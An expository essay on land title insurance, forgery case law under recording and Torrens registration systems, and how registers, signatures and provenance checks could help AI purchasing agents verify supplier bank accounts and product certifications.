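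Title insurers' high return on surplus (their assets minus their liabilities) is weak evidence that they overcharge, because an insurer that expects few claims needs little capital, and any profit is a larger percentage of a small capital base. Title insurers earned 22.2 per cent on their surplus in 2025, against 12.6 per cent for property and casualty insurers, and they also earned the higher return in each of the previous four years. As a share of revenue, however, title insurers' profit was about 6 per cent and the others' was 14 per cent. If title insurers had made no profit, the average policy would have cost only about $96 less.

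Any large overcharge must therefore be in the costs, especially the agents' share. Insurers' pricing gives some reason to suspect one. The average premium on a commercial property rose by 22 per cent in 2025, to $4,918, but searching a title is unlikely to have become 22 per cent more work in a year. More valuable property exposes the insurer to larger claims, but claims are only about $4 of every $100. Buyers also have little influence on the price, because the lender requires a policy and others in the sale often recommend the agent. According to the law review article on title insurance pricing, premiums can then stay above the cost of production.

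A public register can raise its prices as well. The English registry's income from fees and charges rose by £101.5 million in 2025–26, largely because of a fee increase the previous year. Indemnities in 2025–26 were 0.49 per cent of revenue, but would have been 0.61 per cent if revenue had stayed at the previous year's level. The ratio is a fifth lower largely because customers paid more for the same guarantee.

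## How forgery and impersonation play out in court

Fraud and forgery cost the English land registry more than any other cause of loss in 2025–26. When a forger sells someone else's land, at least one honest person loses something, and the law determines who. Courts have disagreed on the answer, and the highest courts of Ontario and Malaysia each reversed their own decision within ten years.

### One forged sale under three rules

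Suppose Ms Park lives abroad and owns an empty house worth 300,000. An impostor with false papers sells it to Mr Bell for the full price and disappears with the money. A year later Bell, who suspects nothing, sells it to Mrs Cole, also for 300,000.

Under recording, a forged deed transfers no title. Bell never owned the house, so he had nothing to sell to Cole, and Park keeps it no matter when she discovers the forgery. Whoever holds the worthless deed at that point bears the loss, unless a title insurer covers it.

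Registration systems follow one of two rules. Under immediate indefeasibility, an honest buyer's title is safe as soon as the registry enters it, so Bell keeps the house. Under deferred indefeasibility, Park can take the house back from Bell, but not from Cole once Cole has registered.

| | Park discovers the fraud while Bell holds the house | Park discovers the fraud after Cole has registered |
|---|---|---|
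| **Recording** | Park keeps the house; Bell or his insurer loses 300,000 | Park keeps the house; Cole or her insurer loses 300,000, and Cole may be able to sue Bell |
| **Deferred indefeasibility** | Park keeps the house; Bell loses 300,000 and may have no claim on the fund | Cole keeps the house; Park claims on the fund |
| **Immediate indefeasibility** | Bell keeps the house; Park claims on the fund | Cole keeps the house; Park claims on the fund |

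Each rule makes somebody responsible for noticing the fraud. Under recording, Bell has to notice it before he pays, and Cole has to spot a forgery in a sale she took no part in. Under the deferred rule, Bell again has to notice before he pays, and if he fails, Park has until Cole registers to notice it herself. Under the immediate rule, Park has to notice before the registry enters Bell's name, and Bell only has to be honest.

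Under any of the rules, the impostor must convince Bell and whoever acts for him. Registration adds an official who examines the transfer, but that official usually sees only documents, while Bell's side is more likely to deal with the seller directly. Bell's side is therefore best placed to check the seller's identity, but the immediate rule gives it the least reason to do so.

In return, buyers face less risk from past forgeries. Suppose one transfer in 1,000 is an undetected forgery and a house has changed hands five times. Under recording, the latest buyer has about a 0.5 per cent chance of lacking title because of a forgery somewhere in the chain. Under the deferred rule, only the latest transfer matters, so the chance is 0.1 per cent, and under the immediate rule it is close to zero. But a registered owner can lose title to a later forgery, unlike an owner with a good recorded title.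 O'Connor's *Double Indemnity* (2003), an Australian study of title insurance and the Torrens funds, describes the immediate rule as moving risk from before a purchase to after it.

### The invented Mr Cameron

The deferred rule goes back to *Gibbs v Messer*, a case from Victoria that reached the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for British colonies, in 1891. Teh (1974) recounts the facts in *Breskvar v. Wall*. Mrs Messer left her certificate of title with her solicitor, Cresswell, and went overseas. He forged a transfer to an invented person, Hugh Cameron, and registered Cameron as owner. He then posed as Cameron's agent, borrowed a large sum from a couple called McIntyre on a forged mortgage, and registered the mortgage.

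Two courts in Victoria held that the mortgage bound Mrs Messer's land, but the Privy Council returned the land to her free of the mortgage. Lord Watson held that a forged transfer or mortgage stays void after registration, though the next honest buyer can get a good title through it. This exception did not protect the McIntyres, because they had dealt with a forger rather than with anyone the register named as owner. Lord Watson said that such people "do not transact on the faith of the register".

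Lord Watson added that if Cameron had been a real accomplice and had signed the mortgage himself, the McIntyres would have kept it. The two situations look identical to a lender, since the register names Cameron as the owner in both.

Teh also argues that if a void transfer gives the registered person nothing, it is hard to explain how that person can pass a good title to anyone else. Judges in Australia and New Zealand disagreed about the rule for decades. In *Clements v Ellis* (1934), Beamsley had forged the discharge of a mortgage on land that Clements was buying. The High Court of Australia split two against two on whether the lender, Ellis, could have his mortgage back. The tie left the lower court's decision in Ellis's favour in place, so the deferred rule survived in Australia without a majority.

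### A forged signature in a marriage

The Privy Council's *Frazer v Walker* (1967) decided the question the other way for New Zealand. Mr and Mrs Frazer owned a farm property in a suburb of Auckland. Mrs Frazer arranged to borrow £3,000 against it from a couple, the Radomskis, claiming to act for her husband as well. She forged his signature on the mortgage and took the document to her solicitors, where a clerk witnessed both her signature and the forged one already on the page. When she failed to repay the loan, the Radomskis auctioned the property. The buyer, Walker, registered in November 1962 and sued for possession.

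Frazer argued that the mortgage was void and that the sale was therefore void too. New Zealand's Court of Appeal rejected this solely because Walker was an honest purchaser. The deferred rule would also have protected him, since he was in the same position as Cole in the example. The Privy Council went further and held that registration had made the Radomskis' own mortgage good against Frazer, and that only actual fraud by the registered holder or the holder's agent could have undone it. A registered owner still had to answer personal claims, such as one for breach of contract.

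The two rules would have produced different results if Frazer had gone to court before Walker registered. Under the deferred rule, he could have had the mortgage removed from his share of the property, and the Radomskis would have borne the loss.

Australia's High Court adopted the immediate rule in *Breskvar v Wall* (1971), holding that registration had passed ownership even though a stamp-duty law made the transfer void. The change should have cost the assurance funds money, because an owner who loses land under the new rule can claim. Under the old rule, the owner got the land back, and the deceived buyer had no claim because in law the buyer had never held an interest to lose. But according to O'Connor, the New South Wales Law Reform Commission found no evidence of a significant effect on claims. Forged sales may have been too rare to affect the number of claims noticeably, or too few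 victims may have got through the claims process.

### Ontario asks who could have stopped it

In *Household Realty v Liu* (2005), Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a decision that a fraudulently signed mortgage bound an innocent homeowner once it was registered, according to Law Times' *Court looking for middle ground in Lawrence*. The ruling caused an outcry in the press. In November 2005, someone posing as Susan Lawrence of Toronto sold her home for C$318,000 to a second impostor, who called himself Thomas Wright and mortgaged it to Maple Trust.

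According to Law Times' *Ruling returns title on home to fraud victim*, Maple Trust's lawyer argued that a title should be valid as soon as it was registered, even after a fraudulent transfer. Lawrence's side argued that a forged document should be void for all time and all purposes. In 2007, a panel of five judges, one of whom had sat in the 2005 case, rejected both arguments and admitted that the earlier decision had been wrong. In a passage quoted by the lawyers Marr and Hartman, Justice Gillese wrote that if Lawrence were right, nobody could rely on the register, because one fraudulent link would break the chain of title forever.

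The judge chose the deferred rule because the person who deals with the fraudster, unlike later buyers, has an opportunity to avoid the fraud. Maple Trust had that opportunity, so it lost its mortgage. But if it had already sold the house to an honest buyer to recover its loan, Lawrence would have lost her home.

A claimant's opportunity to avoid the fraud soon proved more important than how many people stood between the claimant and the forger. In a case that Macdonald, an Ontario judge, heard later in 2007, a fraudster had used a fictitious power of attorney (a document that lets one person sign for another) to sell Paul Reviczky's property to an honest buyer named Meleknia, who borrowed most of the price from HSBC. The bank argued that it was one step removed from the fraud because it had dealt only with Meleknia. Wise Law Blog (2008) reports that the bank lost because the opportunity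 to avoid the fraud had become central to the rule. HSBC had financed the sale that depended on the false document, so it was well placed to ask about that document.

Gowling WLG's *Ontario court revisits priorities among multiple victims of mortgage fraud* explains the theory that only the first buyer has an opportunity to investigate the transaction. Whether that opportunity is real depends on the forgery, since a buyer who meets a well-prepared impostor may be little more likely to notice the fraud than the next buyer. Still, the rule puts the loss on someone who could have paid for a better check, which a mortgage lender can afford more easily than a homeowner can.

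Ontario also wrote the rule into its legislation. According to practicePRO's *You can rely on the register except when you can't* (2015), registration no longer makes a fraudulent document effective if it was registered on or after 19 October 2006, but genuine documents that follow it remain valid.

The rule does not cover misuse of real authority. Mondaq's *Mortgage provided by corporate borrower with apparent authority is not a fraudulent instrument* describes a later appeal about a woman who mortgaged a company's property without permission. The mortgage stood because she had signed as herself and appeared to have the authority. The note cites an earlier case in which a judge called forgery a matter of "authenticity, not truth". Likewise, a supplier's bookkeeper who replaces the firm's bank details with her own would pass every test of authenticity.

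Justice Gillese's reasoning clearly implies that the keeper of a directory of suppliers' bank accounts should bear the loss when a thief submits a false change of account. The keeper has the opportunity to avoid the fraud. The paying firm never sees the false change, unlike in land, where the deceived buyer's side submits the forged transfer. A firm that relied on an emailed invoice, however, is in Bell's position.

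### Malaysia's nine years with the other rule

Boonsom Boonyanit, a Thai woman, owned two plots in Penang. According to Halid and Hassim, an impostor used a photocopied passport and two false declarations, one saying the title deed was lost and one altering the name on the title, to sell the land to a company, Adorna Properties, for RM1.8 million. Boonsom's son learned of the sale from a newspaper advertisement in 1989. EdgeProp's *Federal Court sets right land fraud decision* adds that the impostor's passport number differed from the real owner's, so comparing the two could have exposed her.

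Boonsom proved the forgery, but the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, let Adorna keep the land. Boonsom had died in May 2000, shortly before the ruling, and her family twice failed to have it reviewed. The rule that protected Adorna left the family without the land, and Malaysia has no assurance fund from which they could claim compensation.

The ruling depended on a single exception in Malaysia's National Land Code. One subsection allows a court to cancel a title obtained by forgery. The next subsection lets courts cancel later holders' titles too, but protects honest purchasers. The judges applied that protection to the first buyer as well. In *Demise of Deferred Indefeasibility Under the Malaysian Torrens System?*, Teo (2002) argued that the judges had misread the law and that other courts should not follow them.

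Lower courts mostly had to follow the Federal Court's decision. In 2005 a High Court judge, Arifin Zakaria, heard a case about owners who had agreed to sell three plots for RM7.5 million and received only RM200,000. They then discovered that a bank held a charge (a form of mortgage) on the land for a RM16 million loan to somebody else. He found that their signatures on the charge were forgeries, but ruled for the bank because the Federal Court's decision bound him. The Court of Appeal later reversed him on another ground.

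Five years later, as Chief Judge of Malaya, he wrote the main judgment in *Tan Ying Hong v Tan Sian San & Ors* (2010), in which the Federal Court of Malaysia overruled the Boonsom decision. Tan had learned from a bank's demand in 1985 that someone had used a forged power of attorney to charge his land as security for RM300,000 in loans to a timber company. The court cancelled the charges 25 years later and held that the bank's good faith made no difference.

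Chief Justice Zaki Azmi, who agreed, used three owners to explain the restored rule. If A loses land to B through a forgery, A can recover it even if B knew nothing about the forgery, but if C then buys it from B honestly and for value, C keeps it. He also wrote that unscrupulous people were known to have exploited the earlier error "by falsely transferring titles to themselves". If that is right, the rule that protected the first buyer also attracted forgers, but he gave no figures. Halid and Hassim cite police statistics showing 409 reported land-fraud cases from 2015 to 2019, with between 59 and 102 a year. Land fraud therefore continued after the reversal, but without figures for earlier years, these statistics can't show whether the reversal reduced it.

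Teo (2010), in *Deferred Indefeasibility Reinstated in the Malaysian Torrens System*, welcomed the end of what he called an unfortunate saga of uncertainty and conflicting decisions. Kannaperan and Koo (2020), in *He-Con Sdn Bhd v Bulyah bt Ishak & Anor [2020]* also treat the choice between the two rules as settled. However, Halid and Hassim think it is unclear whether a bank that lends to B counts as B or as C, the question on which HSBC lost in Ontario. They also report that C must now show that the purchase was genuine and that C was not careless.

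### Compensation with conditions

Where the immediate rule applies, Park is protected only as far as she can claim on the fund. O'Connor shows that while Australian courts were making owners more dependent on the funds, legislatures were making the funds harder to use. Their amendments to the original laws took into account whether the claimant was to blame.

| Place and year of change | Who loses compensation |
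|---|---|
| Victoria, 1954 | Claimants who caused the loss, or contributed substantially to it, by fraud or neglect, or whose solicitor or agent did |
| South Australia, 1983 | Careless claimants, in proportion to their share of the blame |
| Queensland, 1994, and the Northern Territory, 2000 | Much the same people as in Victoria |
| New South Wales, 2000 | Claimants, to the extent that their own acts or omissions led to the loss, or that a negligent or dishonest professional's insurance covers it |

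In Victoria, claimants also have to prove that they were not at fault. In New South Wales, the minister who introduced the change told parliament that when an owner signs a transfer under the influence of fraud, "the victim is assumed to have control over what is occurring". The state's Law Reform Commission had already rejected this view. It also thought it unfair to make people bear the loss caused by a dishonest solicitor, since most clients cannot judge a solicitor's honesty. It proposed instead that the fund pay the victim and then recover the money from the professional.

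Procedural rules prevented other claimants from being compensated. In 2003, four Australian jurisdictions, including South Australia and Tasmania, still made most claimants pursue the wrongdoer first. Claimants generally could not recover the cost of doing so, and some ran out of time to claim on the fund while they were suing someone else. In one New South Wales case, a solicitor registered a forged mortgage on the land of a client, Mrs Mayer, and absconded. Her claim against the Registrar-General failed because it relied on the wrong section of the Act. The Registrar-General later suggested that she might have won under the next section, but she appears never to have received anything. In 1998 the same office fought a claim by arguing that a wrongdoer who could not pay his debts was not insolvent until a court had declared him bankrupt, but the court rejected this argument.

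Canada had similar trouble. *Torrens System*, a case comment in the *Alberta Law Review*, describes a woman who bought land from a city and paid for it, but the Registrar wrongly refused to register her. Alberta's Supreme Court held that the fund did not cover her because she had not been deprived of land. The legislature changed the wording in 1935, more than ten years later. An agent's operator should read a guaranteed register's claims procedure as closely as its promise to pay.

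### How a guarantee weakens care

Legislators made these exclusions because people tend to take less care once someone else covers the loss, and may even deliberately cause or inflate one. Insurers call the first "morale hazard" and the second "moral hazard", while most economists call both moral hazard.

Suppose an extra identity check would cost Bell 60 and cut the chance that his seller is an impostor from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. On a house worth 300,000, the check prevents an average loss of 240. Bell therefore has a reason to pay for it only if he bears more than a quarter of the loss, and he has none if a guarantee covers everything. A guaranteed register could refund, say, 70 per cent of the loss and still leave its users with good reason to check a suspicious entry.

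The Australian exclusions do this badly because they penalise Park, who usually had no part in the sale. O'Connor accepts that some owners unwisely hand over a signed form or sign documents without reading them, but she doubts that the exclusions change behaviour, since most people don't know about the exclusions or the risk. She thinks forged sales succeed mainly because forgers are dishonest and registries use weak identity checks, which governments had been unwilling to improve.

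The loss of care is easier to see with private insurance. O'Connor reports that title insurers won business in Canada by covering lenders who went without an up-to-date survey report. The lender paid a $200 premium and saved up to $800. In Australia, an insurer told lenders that borrowers no longer needed to do any searches, and offered not to sue conveyancing lawyers for honest mistakes.

Skipping a check makes sense when it costs more than the losses it prevents. An insurer that pays for those losses has a strong incentive to compare the two accurately, but it counts only its own customer's losses. Under the immediate rule, Park may lose her house because a lender skipped an identity check, and the lender's insurer pays her nothing. Park could buy her own policy. In 1997, the insurer First American began selling cover for forgeries that happen after the purchase, and its Australian policy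 paid up to twice the purchase price even if the owner had been careless.

### Impersonation now, and the defences

In the United States, the impostor's trick in the example is called seller impersonation. Criminals favour vacant land and houses without a mortgage, because there is no occupant to notice the sale or no lender to repay. They deal by email and telephone and sign the papers remotely. The real owner keeps the land but may need a court order to clear the false deed from the records. The buyer or the title insurer loses the money.

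In England and Wales, HM Land Registry prevented 63 fraudulent registrations in 2025–26, on property worth more than £63 million. It had identified 86 fraudulent applications the year before, and the fall may reflect fewer attempts or fewer discoveries. The registry also describes an investigation that began with a report to its fraud line about several addresses. Staff linked the addresses to a group of people and companies, some using false names, whose activities affected 29 applications across London and the South East. The registry cancelled the fraudulent ones, and in April 2025 a court sentenced the main offender to ten years in prison for 76 fraud and identity offences. A central registry can make such connections because it receives every application, whereas a title searcher examines one property at a time.

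Owners in the court cases mostly discovered the fraud by luck or too late. Mrs Messer found out when she came home, Boonsom's son from a newspaper, and Tan from a bank's demand. The registry's free Property Alert service is meant to warn owners in time to object. It notifies the account holder as soon as an application to change the property's records arrives. More than 900,000 accounts were active by March 2026, 14.6 per cent more than a year earlier, but that is only about one account for every 30 titles on the register.

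An alert's timing matters as much as its reach. Under the immediate rule, an owner needs the alert before the registry approves the transfer. Under the deferred rule, the owner needs it before the next sale. In a recording system, the owner keeps the land even if the alert comes late, but by then the buyer has paid.

Identity checks are meant to stop impostors earlier. Since August 2025 the registry has been ready to accept qualified electronic signatures, which require a provider to verify the signer's identity beforehand with methods such as facial recognition. The signed file shows any later alteration, and the deed needs no witness. Frazer's wife could not have obtained such a signature in his name as easily as she obtained a clerk's signature. But the check depends on the provider's ability to recognise a live person. AI tools can produce convincing faces and documents, and if an impostor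 deceives the provider once, the false signature will look as sound as a real one.

An owner in England and Wales can also have a restriction entered on the title. The registry then refuses to register a sale or mortgage until a conveyancer certifies that the person who signed is the registered owner. Unlike an alert, a restriction doesn't depend on the owner responding, but it adds work to every genuine sale. A supplier could ask a directory for similar protection, so that a change of bank account takes effect only after someone confirms it by phone.

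### Forgeries in a trail and in a register

A forgery at any link in a trail invalidates every later link, even if the forgery is old and many honest people have relied on it. Anyone tracing a claim has to judge every link, because a forger needs only one that nobody checks well. A forged document remains false over time, so a later buyer's searcher can still discover it.

A register protects later users from old forgeries by treating the forged transactions as valid. In *Credit Foncier v Bennett*, a 1962 case from British Columbia that the *Alberta Law Review* comment describes, a forger registered a mortgage on the Bennetts' land and sold the mortgage to an honest buyer, who sold it on to a finance company. The company's solicitors searched the title and found nothing wrong. The court upheld the mortgage and left the Bennetts to recover their loss from the fund. Marr and Hartman write that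 a fraud becomes valid once it has been "laundered" through an innocent purchaser.

Forgers therefore concentrate on the moments when a register accepts something new. The most obvious is a transfer of ownership. Another is first registration, where Austin's false affidavit defeated a lender and eventually California's fund. Smaller changes can do as much damage. Boonsom's impostor began with a missing deed and a corrected name. In the Ontario case *R.A. & J. Family Investment v Orzech*, someone registered a forged discharge that removed a lender's mortgage. A bank relied on the cleared title to make a loan, and the first lender lost its priority. A later forgery on the same title moved one lender's claim behind another's. The judge found that none of the lenders had been careless.

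An agent that looks up a supplier in a directory should therefore check when the entry last changed and what changed, including the telephone number or contact name. It can rely on an account number that has stayed the same for three years and that the firm has paid without complaint. If both the telephone number and the account number changed last week, the agent should go back to tracing for that one payment and call the number in the old contract.

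## Which kinds of fact a register can settle

When an honest buyer registers a forged transfer under the immediate rule, the entry makes the buyer the owner. The entry can do this because ownership is whatever the law recognises it to be, and the law can require everyone to accept the entry. A regulator's entry can't make a drug safe in the same way, because a drug that damages the liver will still harm patients if it is listed as safe.

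A status fact is made true by an authority's act, such as who owns a house or who holds a licence or a domain name (a website's address). A descriptive fact, such as whether a drug works, doesn't depend on what any register records. Land registration's strongest feature is that an entry overrides rival evidence, which is possible only for status facts.

### How an entry can make itself true

The philosopher John Searle argues that people create money, government, property and marriage by declaring that they exist, and keep them in existence in the same way. He defines a declaration as changing the world by "bringing that state of affairs into existence", as quoted in a review of his work in The New York Review of Books. A registrar who enters a buyer's name in a land register makes a declaration of this kind. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 77* explains that in England and Wales the entry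 is conclusive about who owns the land, although people can still apply to change it.

Most lists are weaker than this, and an objection to Searle helps explain why. Searle had written that money needs some physical form, even if only a blip on a computer disk. In his exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher Barry Smith replies that the blip is a record of money, not money itself. Many official lists are records in the same way. If a regulator suspends an electrician's licence on Friday but doesn't update its website until Monday, the website is wrong over the weekend.

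An agent's operator can judge how much a register settles by asking what prevails when an entry conflicts with something else. For ownership of English land, the entry prevails until someone changes it. For the electrician's licence, the regulator's decision prevails over the entry on its website. For a drug's safety, what happens to patients prevails over both the regulator's decision and the register entry.

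Even a land register is conclusive about only some facts. According to HM Land Registry's guide to boundaries, most title plans show only the general position of a boundary, and if neighbours dispute the exact line, only a court or tribunal can determine it. The registry does not investigate the exact line at first registration. Where a natural, non-tidal river separates two plots, the boundary moves with the river if it shifts gradually, but stays in the old bed if a flood suddenly cuts a new channel. The plan can't settle where such a boundary lies, because the law ties it to a physical fact that the registry does not control.

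The trade site btw.media, which compares land registers with internet address registers, calls a land register "authoritative for specified propositions". An agent therefore needs to know which propositions a register covers before relying on an entry.

### Sorting the hard cases

Many facts that sound like a single question have a status part and a descriptive part.

| Question | What makes the answer true | What a register can settle | What it leaves open |
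|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds a licence? | The licensing authority's decision | Who may do the work | Whether the holder does it well |
| Has a journal retracted a paper? | The journal's decision | Whether the paper still has the journal's backing | Whether its findings are true |
| Who are a company's directors? | The company's own appointments | Whom outsiders may treat as directors, if the law protects people who rely on the list | Who really runs the company |
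| What was a product's test result? | What happened to the sample in the laboratory | Which laboratory reported which result, and for which model | Whether the goods on sale match the sample |
| How many people died in a disaster? | The deaths themselves | Which figure is official | Whether the figure is right |
| Who said a sentence? | Someone's having said it | Who signed a record of it, and when | Whether the record is accurate |

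Licences and retractions are the clearest status facts. Some laws make the entry itself the licence, as with a register of doctors, so there is no separate decision that could differ from it. Directorships are less clear, because a company can appoint a director today and notify the public register next week.

A casualty count is descriptive, but it also depends on an authority's choice of definition. Many countries count a road death only if the victim dies within 30 days of the crash. Changing that limit would change the official total even if the same people died.

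An agent can get a complete answer about whether a journal has retracted a paper. But the agent usually needs to know whether the result is true, and retraction is only a clue to that, because a retracted paper may contain a correct result and a false result may go unretracted for decades.

### What registering a fact enables and obstructs

*Of Property and Information* (Bell and Parchomovsky, 2016) describes how a register makes lawful sales easier, makes stolen property harder to sell, and helps owners find out what they own. A directory of bank accounts could do the same by speeding up payments to a genuine supplier, returning a mismatch for a thief's account, and letting the supplier discover that somebody had claimed an account in its name.

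Bell and Parchomovsky's best evidence that registers obstruct theft comes from a Norwegian bicycle register. Between 1995 and 2004, the estimated number of thefts fell from 100,000 to 60,000 a year, and thefts reported to insurers fell from 18,100 to 9,468. They call their data far from definitive. The figures include no comparison with a place that lacked a register, so other causes may explain part of the fall.

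All three functions depend on a close match between the entry and the thing it describes. According to Bell and Parchomovsky, thieves can break that match by altering the thing, as when they cut a stolen car into parts, by disguising it with new number plates, or by taking over the entry, either by hacking the register or by impersonating the owner. Each method has a counterpart in the helmet trade. A factory can switch to a cheaper plastic after certification, a counterfeiter can print a certified model number on an untested helmet, and a fraudster can pose as the manufacturer to the standards body.

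For this reason, Bell and Parchomovsky consider registers most useful for things that are hard to alter, such as land and famous paintings, and nearly pointless for "a nondescript crate of widgets". Helmets, like widgets, are easy to alter. A register is more useful for bank accounts, because a thief who changes the account number no longer receives the money.

### Land is finite and claims are not

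England and Wales have a fixed area of land, and about nine-tenths of it is registered. The number of possible claims is not fixed. A supplier can make separate claims that a helmet meets a standard, has passed a test and is suitable for building sites, and can publish another within seconds.

Bell and Parchomovsky describe the resulting trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The stronger the proof a register demands, the fewer mistakes it makes, but the fewer people use it. In the extreme case, it never errs and lists almost nothing. Most claims will therefore stay outside any register that guarantees its entries.

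A claim's absence from the register means little, because claims over land in England and Wales commonly go unregistered, even though few plots do. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) makes a similar point in its rules for what AI agents with long-term memory may assert, which is that a claim can lack the required support and still be true.

The reply to this objection is that agents often act on status facts, which are far fewer than descriptive ones. To buy or book something, an agent has to know who holds an account, whether a company exists and whether a seller has a licence. Some authority decides each of these facts, and thousands of buyers may need the answer. This reply is convincing for purchases and bookings, but much weaker for an agent that advises on medical treatment or summarises research, where most of the important facts are descriptive.

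### Changes that trigger no check

Where land is registered, a sale transfers ownership only when the registry records it, so the registrar sees every sale. But a supplier can rewrite a web page without telling anyone.

Content Credentials partly solve this problem. They are signed records of a file's history that follow a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signer's software ties the record to the file, for example with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents (C2PA, 2025). If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches and the record becomes invalid. A trusted time-stamp also shows that the file existed by a certain date.

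The history may still have gaps. Under C2PA, someone can edit a file without updating its record, and a later signer can attach a new record, so anyone who relies on the file has to trust that signer. More importantly, the code detects changes to the certificate but not to the helmet.

Registers of descriptive facts therefore need regular inspections. Suppose that 2 per cent of certified factories change their materials each year without reporting it, and that inspectors visit annually and never miss a change. On a typical day, about 1 per cent of the entries will be wrong, because the last visit was on average six months ago. Monthly visits would cut this to about 0.08 per cent but would require twelve times as many inspections. More careful checks at first registration would not help, because every entry was correct when it was made.

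### Losses that money cannot repair

Compensation works in land law because land has a market price. When California's fund owed the Gills for their farm, the court could set the sum at $48,000. If an agent reads a wrong dose from a register and a patient dies, a court can award money, but that cannot bring the patient back.

The two losses also differ for society. When the law lets an honest buyer keep a house and compensates the old owner, somebody still gets to live in it, whereas nobody gains when a patient takes ten times the right dose. The patient may also have had no say in whether the hospital's agent trusted the register.

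Ruoff's advice that registries should work fast and let the compensation fund cover a few mistakes therefore suits a directory of bank accounts but not a list of drug doses. A guarantee on doses would still be useful, because a keeper who must pay for errors has a reason to check entries carefully. But an operator choosing such a register should give more weight to its error rate than to the compensation it offers.

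### One wrong entry, a thousand wrong payments

A wrong entry in a directory can mislead every agent that consults it, whereas one in a land register usually harms a single owner or buyer, because a house goes through only one sale at a time.

Suppose 1,000 firms each owe the same supplier 8,000, and a thief is trying to divert the payments. If each firm traces the account itself and has a 1 per cent chance of being fooled, about ten firms will pay the thief and lose 80,000 between them. If their mistakes are independent, more than 25 firms will almost never be fooled. If the firms instead use a directory that has a 0.1 per cent chance of listing the thief's account as the supplier's, the average total loss falls to 8,000. But when the entry is wrong, all 1,000 firms pay the thief and lose 8 million.

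The size of that loss also attracts criminals. Bell and Parchomovsky use the term "information–asset paradox" for the danger that a better register can put the things it lists at greater risk. If a comprehensive register has weak security, thieves can take property by changing the entry, without touching the property itself. Bell and Parchomovsky cite thieves who broke into the Czech register of carbon-emission allowances and reassigned 475,000 of them.

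Agents that trace claims can share errors too. An agent may find the same statement about a helmet on the supplier's page, three retailers' sites and a comparison site, all of which copied the manufacturer's data sheet. He and Yu call this false corroboration. In their scheme, two records count as independent only if each leads back to at least one accepted source and they share no original source. If three independent sources are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, all three are wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time, but if all three copied one data sheet, the chance is still 10 per cent. The calculation for 1,000 firms therefore makes tracing look more reliable than it is if the firms' agents consult the same pages or run on the same model.

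When a shared register contains a mistake, its keeper can correct the entry once for every agent that consults it afterwards, whereas separate traces need separate corrections. Agents that have stored the old answer must check the register again.

### Certifying who made a claim

A register can certify who made a descriptive claim even when it can't certify the claim itself. For example, it may be unable to certify that a helmet is strong, but a system of signatures can establish that a named laboratory signed a report on 3 March.

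Text alone can't establish where a message came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is the origin stated in a message. Role-based provenance is the message's position in the conversation, such as the place where the answers of outside programs appear. Authenticated provenance is an origin established by means outside the text. If a thief can write the same words a bank's directory would return, an agent that sees only those words can't tell the two apart, so any extra trust it gives the directory also goes to the thief.

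Authentication uses a secret key to stop a thief from forging the directory's answers. The directory calculates a code from its answer and the key, and a separate program checks the code before the agent relies on the answer. A random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The thief's best remaining options are to steal the key or corrupt the directory itself.

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for digital certificates, states that a valid signature does not make a claim true, and C2PA says the same of Content Credentials. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, trust depends on the signer's identity, which a program checks by consulting C2PA's list of organisations that may issue certificates to signers. A trace through signed files therefore also ends at a register, but one that covers only who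 may vouch for whom.

He and Yu draw the same distinction for agents. A signature shows where a message came from, not whether the sender was honest, accurate or independent of other sources. They tested this on 24 cases they wrote themselves. A rule based on source labels let through 18 of 19 unsafe statements, while their full set of checks stopped all 19 and let through the five that had proper support. The cases show that the checks work as designed, but not how well they would work on ordinary language. A signature has the same limit when the signer is an AI agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that proves which agent is calling can't guarantee what that agent will do.

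Certified authorship identifies someone who can be held responsible for a claim, though it can't stop them from lying. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that web pages declare whether a human supervised their content. A content farm, a site that mass-produces pages, could lie about this, so the proposal requires signed certificates that show who made the declaration. It relies on reputational damage and legal penalties to deter fraud, which works only if the signer has a reputation to lose or is within reach of a court. An accredited laboratory meets both conditions, but a farm that can register a new name every week may not meet either.

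### Limits on the guarantee

Shared errors and high damages make a guarantee expensive, but a register's keeper can limit what it promises. In the example of the 1,000 firms, a fair price for full cover is 8 per firm. At that price, the directory would need 1,000 rounds of fees to pay one claim for 8 million, and the error could come in the first round. California's fund failed because it, too, had collected too little to pay a claim.

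If the directory caps its liability at 1 million for each wrong entry, the fair price falls to 1 per firm and the keeper needs much smaller reserves. When an entry is wrong, each firm recovers 1,000 of its 8,000 loss. A firm's average uninsured loss is then 7, compared with 80 if it had traced the account itself, so the capped directory is still much better. The cap protects the keeper from ruin, but an operator whose firm could not survive the uninsured loss should buy separate insurance or split its largest payments.

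The terms also have to specify which losses are covered. For internet address registers, btw.media proposes four questions. Was the entry wrong, or did the registry break its own procedure? Did the claimant reasonably rely on the entry? Did the error cause a measurable loss of a kind the registry had agreed to cover? Did the claimant's own fraud or carelessness contribute? These questions closely follow the English indemnity. The second is harder to answer when an AI agent relies on the entry. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The directory's contract should therefore specify whether a query from a firm's agent counts as reliance by the firm.

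A guarantor can cover a descriptive fact as well. An insurer could promise to pay for replacements, and perhaps for injuries, if a certified helmet breaks below its rated force.

### The account and the helmets

The purchasing agent's question about the bank account is mostly about status. The bank decides who holds the account, and the agent can't easily find this out for itself. Bell and Parchomovsky argue that a state should make a register conclusive only where it can verify the facts much better than private parties can. Banks have that advantage here. The possible loss is 8,000, and money can compensate for it.

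The descriptive part of the question is whether the name on the account belongs to the company the firm deals with. A thief might open an account for a new company with almost the same name as the supplier's, and the directory would correctly return a match. The agent should therefore take the supplier's full legal name and company number from the signed contract, not the invoice, and send those to the directory.

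The question about the helmets has three parts. The standards body's list can settle whether it still certifies the model, which is a status fact. A signature can settle whether the laboratory issued the certificate, which is a question of authorship. Somebody has to examine the goods to find out whether these 400 helmets match the sample that the laboratory tested, which is a descriptive question.

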